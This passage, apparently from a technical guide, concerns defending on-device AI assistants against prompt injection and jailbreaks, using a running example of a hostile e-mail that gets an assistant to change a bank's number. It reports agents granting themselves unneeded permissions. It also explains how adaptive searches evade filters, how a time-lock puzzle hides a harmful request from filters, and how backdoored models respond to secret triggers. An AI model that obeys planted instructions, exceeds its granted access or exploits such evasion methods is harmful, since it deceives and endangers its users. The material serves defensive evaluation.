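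Both models operated phone apps, but they are large (Qwen's has 397 billion parameters) and ran on servers, so the results don't show how a small on-device model would respond to a warning. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested a similar technique, marking untrusted text, on eight open-weight models, seven of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. On AgentDojo, the agent test that Meta used for Prompt Guard 2, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time without the marking and 16.5% with it.

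Chen and colleagues also tried a stronger defence on Qwen. They kept the warning and added a scanner for planted instructions and a check before each action, but successful attacks fell only from 47 to 45. The scanner was good at spotting blatant commands, but many planted instructions looked like ordinary content for the app they were in, as a message about a bank's new phone number would.

### Checking the answer

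Google also tells developers to check the model's output before showing it or acting on it. For example, the app can require a summary to be plain text of a certain length and reject one that contains code. Like other format limits, these checks won't catch a false sentence that meets the requirements.

A trained output filter checks the model's answer for harmful content. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that answers can be easier to judge than prompts, because the evidence of harm is usually in the answer. Its 2-billion-parameter filter, ResponseGuard, classifies the request and answer together in a single pass. An app can rerun the filter after each sentence while the main model is still writing. If the app displays text as it is generated, a check on the finished answer would come too late to keep harmful text off the screen.

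*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that scores every token as the main model produces it. The filter delays the answer only if it is slower than the main model. Each step took about 22 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, while Gemini Nano needed about 91 milliseconds per token on a Pixel 9 Pro. The filter could still delay the answer on a phone, because the phone's chip is much slower than an H100 and would have to run both models at once.

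### SAFESHIELD's four decisions

SAFESHIELD, the chain of checks that Zhou and colleagues built for small models, helps to show how much an output check adds. It makes four decisions about each request:

1. **Admission:** whether to process the request at all. This check uses lists of harmless and forbidden patterns, along with Prompt Guard 2.
2. **Routing:** how to handle the request. A message that suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, can trigger special instructions to the main model.
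3. **Evidence:** whether the documents that the system has found are relevant enough to base an answer on.
4. **Release:** whether the user gets the answer. The system looks for harmful content, generates the answer several times to see whether the versions agree, and checks the answer against any documents it found.

The researchers sent 400 harmful requests to the system, with Qwen3-4B as the main model, and switched off the input and output checks in turn.

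| Checks running | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 1 | 0.3 s |
| Input only | 1 | 0.3 s |
| Output only | 27 | 4.0 s |
| Neither | 66 | 2.4 s |

The output check made no difference while the input check was running, but without the input check it stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It is therefore a useful backup, though it lets many attacks through. The test also favoured the input check, because the harm was usually visible in the request.

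The added time matters more on a phone. In a separate test of the agreement check, the researchers used five versions of each answer. At Gemini Nano's speed, generating five more versions of a 100-token summary would add about 45 seconds.

In another test, with 200 harmful requests, the admission check still ran but the system ignored its verdict. The share of harmful requests that got through rose from 18.5% to 46.0%. It is hardly surprising that ignoring a filter makes a system less safe, but the increase shows how many requests the later checks failed to catch. (The 46.0% may not count all of the main model's own refusals. In a separate test of the same prompts, the model let through only 31% without any filter.)

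Without the retrieved documents, the release check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because it blocked too many answers. The share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, while the answers it released were about as faithful to the documents as before. An output check that lacks context may therefore annoy users more than it endangers them.

Zhou and colleagues designed SAFESHIELD to handle single requests with no memory of earlier ones. The e-mail assistant works in several steps and can make changes along the way, so it may already have changed the bank's number by the time an output check runs on the summary.

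If a stranger's e-mail gives a false phone number for the bank and the summary repeats it, checking the summary against the e-mail would not catch the error, because the two agree. A search for harmful content would not flag a phone number either. Input and output filters can also miss the same attack, as RSAC showed when one attack got past both of Apple's.

### Giving the assistant fewer tools

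A model changes things on a phone by calling tools, which are functions the app gives it. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises developers to provide only the tools the model needs, each with a single purpose. If the assistant only summarises e-mail, it should have no tool for editing contacts. An attack that tries to change the bank's number in the user's contacts then fails even if the model tries to carry it out.

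Google applies the same principle to reading contacts. Even if the app has permission to read the whole address book, the model should get only a tool that looks up one person by name. This would make it harder to use a hostile e-mail to get the assistant to copy out everyone's details.

An assistant that sometimes edits contacts doesn't need its editing tool for every request. AgentDojo includes a defence in which the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any outside text. On Xu and colleagues' eight models, this cut the attack success rate from 16.9% to 3.0%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 47.2% to 32.7%, presumably because small models often leave out a tool they will need.

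Android's permission pop-ups give less protection when an agent operates the screen, because the agent may answer them itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents granted permissions their tasks did not require. A four-step instruction to consider whether each permission was necessary nearly eliminated the unnecessary grants, but the agents also refused many permissions they needed. Leaving the pop-ups to the user would be safer.

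### Fixing the changes before reading the e-mail

Several newer defences use ordinary code to block actions that don't belong to the user's task. The code checks each action against a description of what the task allows, which the agent's own model usually writes for each request. Xu and colleagues doubted that small models could write these descriptions reliably. They tested four such defences on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, 13 of which had 12 billion or fewer.

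Progent has the model write a policy of permitted actions. IPIGuard has it plan a graph of tool calls, while DRIFT has it plan a sequence of calls with a checklist of values. CaMeL has it write a program, which then runs in a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. The table compares these four defences with CapLite, the researchers' own, over 929 attacks per model.

| Defence | Models with at least one successful attack | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
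|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 14 of 15 | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 13 of 15 | 3.1% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 11 of 15 | 1.5% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 3 of 15 | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 of 15 | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The count of 14 models for Progent overstates its weakness, because a model is counted if even one attack succeeds. Progent still prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. DRIFT's count makes it look more effective than it is, since the four models with no successful attacks completed fewer than 10% of their tasks and were safe mainly because they did so little.

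CaMeL was far more secure than the other defences, but small models often failed to write the programs it requires. With one 8-billion-parameter model, 68% of attempts produced no working program. Using larger models did not make the other defences secure. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, as the models became better at following instructions, including planted ones.

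CapLite doesn't ask the model to write any rules. For the e-mail assistant, it would work as follows:

1. Code sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, using verbs such as "get" and "update" in their names and descriptions. It refuses to run any tool it can't classify.
2. The model gets the user's request and the list of tools, but no e-mail. It lists the changes that the request calls for, leaving blanks for details it doesn't know yet. No later step can add to this list.
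3. The model reads the e-mail and looks up the missing details.
4. Before each change, code checks every value that determines whom or what the change affects, such as a name, phone number or amount. The value must appear in the user's request. If it doesn't, the app asks the user to confirm it.

If the user asks for a summary, the list of allowed changes is empty, so the stranger's e-mail cannot change the bank's number. If the user asks the assistant to change Maria's number to 555-0142, the change goes ahead because the request contains both the name and the number. If the user asks it to save the new number from Maria's latest e-mail, the app has to ask the user first because the request doesn't contain the number.

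None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. This result is more convincing than a filter's perfect score on a fixed list of attacks, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. Even if the model treats everything in the stranger's e-mail as true, it has no way to add a change. However, the guarantee assumes that the app's tools and their descriptions are trustworthy and that the code classifies the tools correctly, as it did for all 74 in the test.

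CapLite makes agents less useful. Under attack, they completed 29.0% of their tasks with CapLite, compared with 50.2% without a defence. The losses were much larger for the most capable small models. Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 27.8% with CapLite. With DRIFT, it completed 73.2%, and 12 of the 929 attacks succeeded. Some developers would reasonably choose DRIFT for that model, especially if a mistake would be easy to reverse.

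Most of the loss comes from making a small model plan its changes before it has read anything. In 43% of the failures on ordinary tasks, the list of changes was wrong or incomplete. Such a plan also can't handle a request like "add everyone who replied to the invitation", because the number of changes depends on the e-mail. Requests for confirmation caused only 8% of the failures. They counted as failures because no user was there to answer, but even if all of those tasks had succeeded, CapLite would have completed only about 34% of ordinary tasks.

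Across the eight models, AgentDojo's conventional injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 47.2% to 26.7%, about the same as CapLite's 25.6%. With the detector, 3.0% of attacks still succeeded. A better detector might block fewer ordinary tasks, but a filter that often interrupts harmless tasks can reduce task completion as much as a strict limit on actions.

CapLite does not protect free text, dates or the final answer, and it did not block attacks that only aimed to put a certain sentence in the answer. An attacker who couldn't change the bank's saved phone number could still get a false one into the summary and hope the user called it.

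### Asking the user to confirm

Both of Google's guides call for a confirmation dialog before risky actions such as sending messages, making purchases or deleting data. Google's promises about its own assistant, Gemini, are narrower. *Android's Agentic Future* says that Gemini can use only the apps the user allows and should ask before making purchases. Google also says that users can watch it work and take over at any point. None of these documents mentions edits to contacts, though changing a bank's saved phone number could cost the user more than many purchases.

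People often approve actions that they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and they allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. The rate is 32% if we exclude a call to an airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many people might welcome. The other six actions included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

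Participants had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own phones. But no attacker was involved, and a real one would try to make the action look reasonable.

Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose to allow such actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that they were asked about. Overall, 60% of those actions went ahead, so the rules gave less protection than asking every time. (Yan recruited part of this group later, which makes the comparison less reliable.)

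The content of the dialog seems to matter a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave each of 80 volunteers one of four versions of the dialog and had them judge six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the dialog showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
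| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The improvement from the first row to the last is much larger, but people took twice as long to decide and rejected a few more safe actions.

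Google recommends a dialog without specifying what it should contain. The e-mail assistant's user would learn very little from "Edit contact?" A better dialog would show that the user asked only for a summary, that the change would replace the bank's number, and that the new number came from a stranger's e-mail. The app's code should assemble this explanation from its own record of what happened, as Hossain and colleagues' system does. If the main model wrote the explanation, the hostile e-mail could influence it too.

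Few people will spend half a minute on every dialog if dialogs appear all day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. Automatic approval had contributed in 80 of them, and some users had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Strict limits on actions also reduce the number of dialogs. Under CapLite's rules, a request to summarise e-mail would never trigger a dialog about changing contacts, because the assistant could not propose that change.

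*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone and giving stronger warnings when it can't. This makes sense for sending an e-mail, but a contact edit is harder to handle because the user has to notice it before restoring the bank's old number, even if the app has kept that number. Google plans a history of which apps an assistant used in the past 24 hours, but this wouldn't show that a number had changed. The app could mark the contact as changed by the assistant and show the old number beside the new one, so the user sees both before calling.

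## Testing the filter against attackers who adapt

Developers usually measure a filter with a static test, which uses a fixed list of known attack prompts. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but real attackers don't have to keep to the list. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or tunes prompts against the particular defence they face. Filters that do well in static tests often do badly against adaptive attacks.

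### Ten models and two lists of known attacks

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) ran a static test on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They collected 94 injection prompts and 73 jailbreaks from forums, code repositories and research papers. They submitted both kinds as the user's own request, so the test did not cover instructions hidden in web pages or e-mail.

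All ten models received the injection prompts, but only the six in the table received the jailbreaks, because long prompts made some models unstable.

| Model | Injection prompts that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded, out of completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 of 94 | 8 of 55 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 of 94 | 49 of 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 of 94 | 1 of 55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 of 94 | 7 of 42 |
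| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 94 | 36 of 52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 of 94 | 0 of 0 |

None of the prompts on the first list worked against Llama 3.2 3B, but most of those on the second did. The results for Qwen3 1.7B were the opposite. A developer who tested with only one of the lists would have badly misjudged both models. Jailbreaks from one online forum never worked, while those from another collection worked half the time.

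The four models missing from the table also resisted all 94 injection prompts, but two of them, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues counted silence as a refusal but warned that it is a different kind of failure. They suspect that a safety mechanism stops these models before they start writing, though a software fault would produce the same empty responses. Sending harmless prompts of similar length would help distinguish the two causes, since a fault would probably silence some of those as well. Qwen3 4B's zero in the jailbreak test isn't evidence of safety either, because the model completed none of its runs.

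In a second round, the researchers gave six models 74 longer and more elaborate prompts and tried five light defences one at a time. The input filter, a list of forbidden phrases and patterns, came last. With the filter running, attacks succeeded about 42% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and more than 30% on Gemma 3 1B. It is unclear how much the filter helped, because the study gives no results for these prompts without a defence.

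The other defences were a stricter system prompt, a comparison with stored attacks, a vote among several answers, and a check of the answer by a second model. The last, which the researchers call self-defence, worked best, cutting the attack success rate to about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B and to zero on two other models. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that refusals built into a model are more robust than external filters. But self-defence is itself an external output filter, because it sends the main model's answer to a separate judge, DeepSeek-R1. The result therefore supports checking answers with a capable model, if the phone has room for one, rather than relying on refusals.

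### Why familiar attacks flatter a filter

Many public collections of attacks consist largely of old, repetitive templates, according to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026). A filter can therefore score well on them by flagging a few suspicious words.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much higher a filter scores when its training and test prompts come from the same collections, as they usually do. Fomin trained classifiers on the activations of four main models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. In the usual test, the classifier for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 91.2% when Fomin left one collection at a time out of the training data and tested on it. Across the four models, which included 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen,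 the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The likely reason is that many of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognises the style of a collection then gets the right answer without having to recognise an attack. (Another classifier that Fomin trained could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.)

Leaving out whole collections makes a static test more accurate, but the test still covers only the attacks the tester includes. At its default threshold of 0.25, the filter in *Reflex-Guard* caught all 160 prompts of two unfamiliar kinds and none of 60 prompts of a third kind. Without that third kind, the filter would have had a perfect score. It caught all 60 when the threshold was lowered to 0.03, but a developer would have to know about the attack to see the need for that change, which would also block more harmless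 prompts.

### Twelve defences against determined attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They used human testers and three kinds of automated attacker, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and search. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

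Four of the defences were filters. The researchers tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, first with a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark and then with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model:

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
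|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the problem look solved. It held up better than the other filters against the adaptive search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as it did without a filter.

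A low attack success rate in a static test may also have nothing to do with the filter. With GPT-5 Mini as the main model, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter, so any filter would have appeared to stop it completely. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter and in 49% with PIGuard.

Prompt Guard 2's results depend heavily on which fixed attack is used. In Meta's own AgentDojo test, the filter prevented most attacks, but here it barely reduced the success of the fixed attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a phone. Prompt Guard cut the success rate from 25.2% to zero for an attack that openly tells the model to drop its earlier instructions, but only from 27.4% to 20.0% for one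 that poses as an important message. This fits the filter's focus on explicit attempts to override instructions.

He and colleagues also ran six adaptive attacks on the same small model. They used 40 cases in which the unprotected model was already vulnerable, so comparing these results with the static ones would exaggerate the effect of adapting. Comparing the adaptive attacks with and without a filter is fairer. On average, these attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time with no filter, 27.9% with Prompt Guard and 33.8% with PIGuard. PIGuard gave no measurable protection against adaptive attacks in these cases, although it had let only 3.3% of the static attacks succeed.

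Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model would probably do better.

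### What filters still stop

Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful but limited. They say filters are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but they found that combining several filters did not stop their adaptive attacks.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, provide evidence for the more hopeful part of this view. They ran ten published jailbreaks through a chain with filters before and after the main model, and found that at least one of the filters they tested could detect nearly all of them. One of the jailbreaks tunes its prompts to the main model but not to the filters. It succeeded 99% of the time against an unfiltered Mistral 7B, but Llama Guard flagged essentially all of its prompts.

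These results somewhat overstate how well the filters would work in practice, because an app has to choose its filter before it knows which attack will come. The first Prompt Guard also caught nearly everything in many of the tests, but Li and Liu found that it blocked almost all harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Still, a filter can stop people who copy a jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails, and they may be most of the attackers many apps face.

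### What a phone gives away

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The score showed when a new version was closer to passing, even if the filter still blocked it. Anyone who holds the files of an on-device filter can compute the same score.

Hiding the filter's score would provide only limited protection. The attackers in the study by He and colleagues saw what the agent did but not the filter's score. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their automated attacker even less information. It did not know which defence was running and learned only how often each attack succeeded, which a thief could learn by counting the payments that arrive. After six rounds of revision, its success rate against PIGuard was 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the main model, up from zero for a fixed attack. With Gemini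 2.5 Flash, it reached only 4.6%. RSAC's researchers, as far as they could determine, had no direct access to the weights of Apple's on-device model, but their attack still usually worked.

Model Armor is a Google cloud product, so running on a server did not in itself protect the filter. The search typically needed only 22 attempts to get past Model Armor, few enough that a provider could easily overlook them. The experiment did not test whether a provider would notice the attempts and suspend the account.

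An attacker practising on a phone runs no such risk and could work quickly. At Gemini Nano's speed on a Pixel 9 Pro, an attempt with a 2,000-token page and a 100-token answer takes about 13 seconds. At that rate, 46 attempts would take ten minutes and 800 would take about three hours. A task with several steps would take longer, and the attacker would need another model to write the attacks.

The filters that Ma and colleagues tested did worst when the user let outside text determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time for such requests, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. An attacker's instruction on a to-do list can look like any other item, so a filter has little to detect. Progent and DRIFT, which limit an agent's actions, kept the success rate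 at or below 11% for every type of request. The limits described for the e-mail assistant therefore matter most when the user's request is vague.

### A test protocol for an on-device filter

Suppose a developer wants to test the filter in the e-mail assistant before release. A static test is a sensible start, because a filter that fails it needs no further testing. The developer should keep whole collections of attacks out of the training data, as Fomin did, and run the same attacks without the filter to see how many the main model resists by itself. The rest of the test could go as follows:

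1. Give the testers everything a real attacker could get. For a filter stored on the phone, this includes its files, its scores and a description of how it works. If the assistant uses a model built into the operating system, the testers may see only that model's answers, because an attacker would probably see no more. They should play both the phone's owner, who types a request, and an outsider, who can only send an e-mail.

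2. Decide how much effort the testers may spend, and report the results at several points along the way. Suppose attacks succeed in 2 of 50 scenarios within ten attempts, 15 within 100 and 30 within 800. A developer who stopped after ten attempts would report a success rate of 4%, while one who continued to 800 would report 60%. UK AISI, the British government's AI safety and security institute, also recommends estimating how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard.

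The developer should run the automated search several times, because its results vary, and have people attack the filter too. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend some time attacking their own defence, because they often know best where it is weak. The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of how well a filter works. In the competition, attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with Prompt Guard 2 and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they tried. It is more informative to count the scenarios that anyone broke and the attempts it took.

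3. Collect harmless text from real use. For the e-mail assistant, volunteers could run the filter on their own inboxes and report only the totals. The developer should also include harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as a colleague's request to update a phone number. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, which makes it easier to see whether a filter reacts to the topic or to the harm. The developer should set the threshold before the attacks begin and then leave it alone. Otherwise, it would be possible to report a high catch rate at one threshold and few false alarms at another.

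4. Test the quantised build on the phone that users will have. In *MOMAT*, quantisation raised the attack success rate on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters by 4.4 percentage points in one test and 3.0 in another. On the 13-billion-parameter version, it lowered the rate by 0.7 and 2.0 points. Since the effect can go either way, a developer cannot simply add a safety margin to the full-precision result.

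To save time, the testers can search for attacks on a computer that runs the same quantised files, then repeat the successful ones on the phone. They should also run part of the search on the phone, because software differences could let through attacks that failed on the computer. They should test long messages there too, since these may exceed the filter's token limit or make the app run out of memory. If the filter crashes or takes too long, the assistant should not process the message without it.

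5. Test the filter alone and then the whole chain. Testing the filter alone shows which attacks it misses, even if the main model happens to refuse them today. Testing the chain shows whether the bank's number actually changes. UK AISI recommends testing safeguards separately and combining the results, since testing everything at once is often impractical. However, the developer cannot simply multiply the separate failure rates, because an attacker who adapts will look for a prompt that gets past all the safeguards. At least some of the attacks should therefore target the complete assistant.

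For each run, the testers should record whether the filter blocked the message, the model refused, the assistant returned nothing or timed out, or the attack succeeded. They should also record whether the user got the summary. A defence that stops an injection by abandoning the user's task has not solved the problem, according to He and colleagues. The app's data can show whether a contact changed, but judging whether an answer is harmful often requires another model. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool such judges too, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

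## What a fast filter cannot detect in principle

Better training may not be enough to stop adaptive attacks that get past a filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that no amount of training can overcome, assuming the existence of time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Under this assumption, there is some model, and some source of hostile prompts that work on it, for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from innocent ones.

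### Time-lock puzzles

The proof uses a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time dividing the result by a fixed number and keeping only the remainder.

Suppose the solver has to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. The rest give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so ten people could not finish sooner by sharing the work.

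Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When powers of 2 are divided by 77, the remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is the same as for 2⁴, which is 16.

In general, the puzzle consists of a starting number r and a number n that is the product of two primes, p and q. The solution after t squarings is

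solution = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use numbers too large to factor. If n has 2,048 binary digits and the puzzle requires a billion squarings, the solver has to do them all in order. The puzzle's maker knows the factors p and q, so needs only a few thousand multiplications.

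Nobody has proved that solvers have no other shortcut. Ball and colleagues assume there is none because of decades of experience in cryptography, which is the usual basis for such assumptions. A powerful enough quantum computer could break this puzzle by factoring n. Cryptographers have designed other time-lock puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but it is an open question whether the theorem can be proved with them.

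### Hiding a request in an innocent prompt

The proof starts with a program that writes innocent prompts like those of ordinary users. The filter has to let these through, because otherwise it could stop every attack by blocking everything.

The program uses random bits, each 0 or 1, to choose between likely words. If "Can you" and "Could you" are equally likely openings, one bit decides between them. Anyone with a copy of the program can work out the bit from the opening.

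This is harder when one word is more likely than another. To choose a common word three-quarters of the time and a rare one otherwise, the program needs two bits. The pair 00 gives the rare word, while 01, 10 and 11 all give the common one, so the pair can't be identified from the common word. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover randomness into the next choice, so that the complete prompt determines the complete string of bits.

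The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and finds the solution with the shortcut.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key.
3. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string that looks random, and runs the program with this string in place of random bits. The result is an innocent-looking prompt.
4. The model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle the slow way, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no harmful request, it answers the visible prompt as usual.

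The filter can also recover the string, because the method is public. But it can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, and without the solution the string looks random. The filter therefore blocks these hostile prompts about as often as innocent ones. If its false positive rate on the program's prompts is 1%, it catches about 1% of the attacks.

The attacker and the model share no secret password, so anyone who knows the method could write such a prompt.

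### How large the gap has to be

*Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, a coauthor of the theorem, explains what "much faster" means. If the model can take t steps, the theorem applies to filters limited to far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were 0.5 and the model could take a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to far fewer than 1,000.

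The theorem shows that a suitable ε exists but does not give its value, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how large a filter needs to be. The theorem also does not cover a filter that is only twice as fast as the model.

The limit on fast filters does not show that a filter as powerful as the model would work. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that attackers might fool such a filter with prompts designed for it. If the filter were that capable and trustworthy, the developer could use it in place of the main model.

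### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns a model that Ball and colleagues built for the proof. An ordinary chat model does not search its prompts for hidden puzzles and solve them. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but argue that flaws that first looked artificial have later caused real damage. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which thieves exploited in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it does not make the flaw the theorem describes any more likely in a particular phone's model.

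The theorem is also about the worst case. A filter could catch every jailbreak currently shared online and still miss the prompts in the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in concluding that jailbreaks will always exist if developers use less computation for safety than for capability. The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every model, but it doesn't establish how well a filter can protect a particular model.

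*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, includes tests on 1,097 existing jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and ShieldGemma 79%. The paper presents these results as support for its theory, but Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three main models in the experiment have. Its misses are therefore unlikely to result from having less computation than those two models. Ordinary training errors could explain them just as well.

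The prompt must also be long enough to hold the hidden string. With a 2,048-bit n, the puzzle alone takes roughly 4,000 bits. If each token carries three bits of randomness, the prompt must be more than 1,300 tokens long. A long web page has enough room for this, but the attack cannot work on the restaurant app, which accepts only a whole number from 1 to 20 and so gets little more than four bits from each user.

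Paraphrasing the prompt before the model processes it would probably scramble the string, which depends on the exact wording. Ball and colleagues show separately that an attack can survive certain edits by a filter if someone can build a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) that survives the same edits. No known watermark survives every kind of edit, and this result also requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key. Paraphrasing could therefore defeat some hidden messages, but it could also change the prompt's meaning, and a phone would need another language model to do it.

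Limits on the model's actions still work, however well an instruction is disguised. The theorem covers only attempts to recognise hostile text, so it does not establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability.

### Models that someone has tampered with

The closest real counterpart to the model in the proof is a model that a supplier has deliberately altered. It would behave normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to expose it.

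A supplier who wanted to exploit the model personally could share a secret key with it instead of using a time-lock puzzle. Ball and colleagues also prove that, with such a key, no filter with a realistic amount of computing power can detect the hostile prompts. This holds even if the filter is slower than the model, so a larger filter would not solve the problem.

Either kind of model would be hard to build from weights alone, since language models are poor at exact arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long. The supplier would probably have to include ordinary program code to do the calculations. An app that accepts only weights from outside, and runs them with its own code, would keep that code out but would not prevent simpler tampering, such as training a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

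### The separate result on output filters

In the attack on input filters, the model answers the harmful request in plain language. An output filter could still catch the answer, so Ball and colleagues needed a different proof for output filters.

In the proof for output filters, the model writes an ordinary-looking answer whose word choices encode a time-lock puzzle. The model can create the puzzle quickly by using the shortcut, but neither the model nor the filter can solve it in the time available. The proof defines harm by a measure that does involve solving the puzzle. This measure represents the effects of using the answer in the real world, and it can require far more computation than any filter could do. Under these conditions, no efficient output filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

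Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. Someone might recognise the harm only after the company had followed the plan. They say that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result therefore has little bearing on a filter that looks for insults or dangerous instructions, which a reader can judge from the text.

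A fast filter cannot detect a false phone number for a bank in an e-mail summary because it lacks information, not computing power. Comparing the number with the one already saved for the bank would reveal the discrepancy at once.

### Whether the gap matters on a phone

A phone's filter is usually far smaller than its main model, and a filter the size of LiteLMGuard does about one two-hundredth of the main model's arithmetic. Because ε is unknown, this ratio is not enough to determine whether the theorem would apply.

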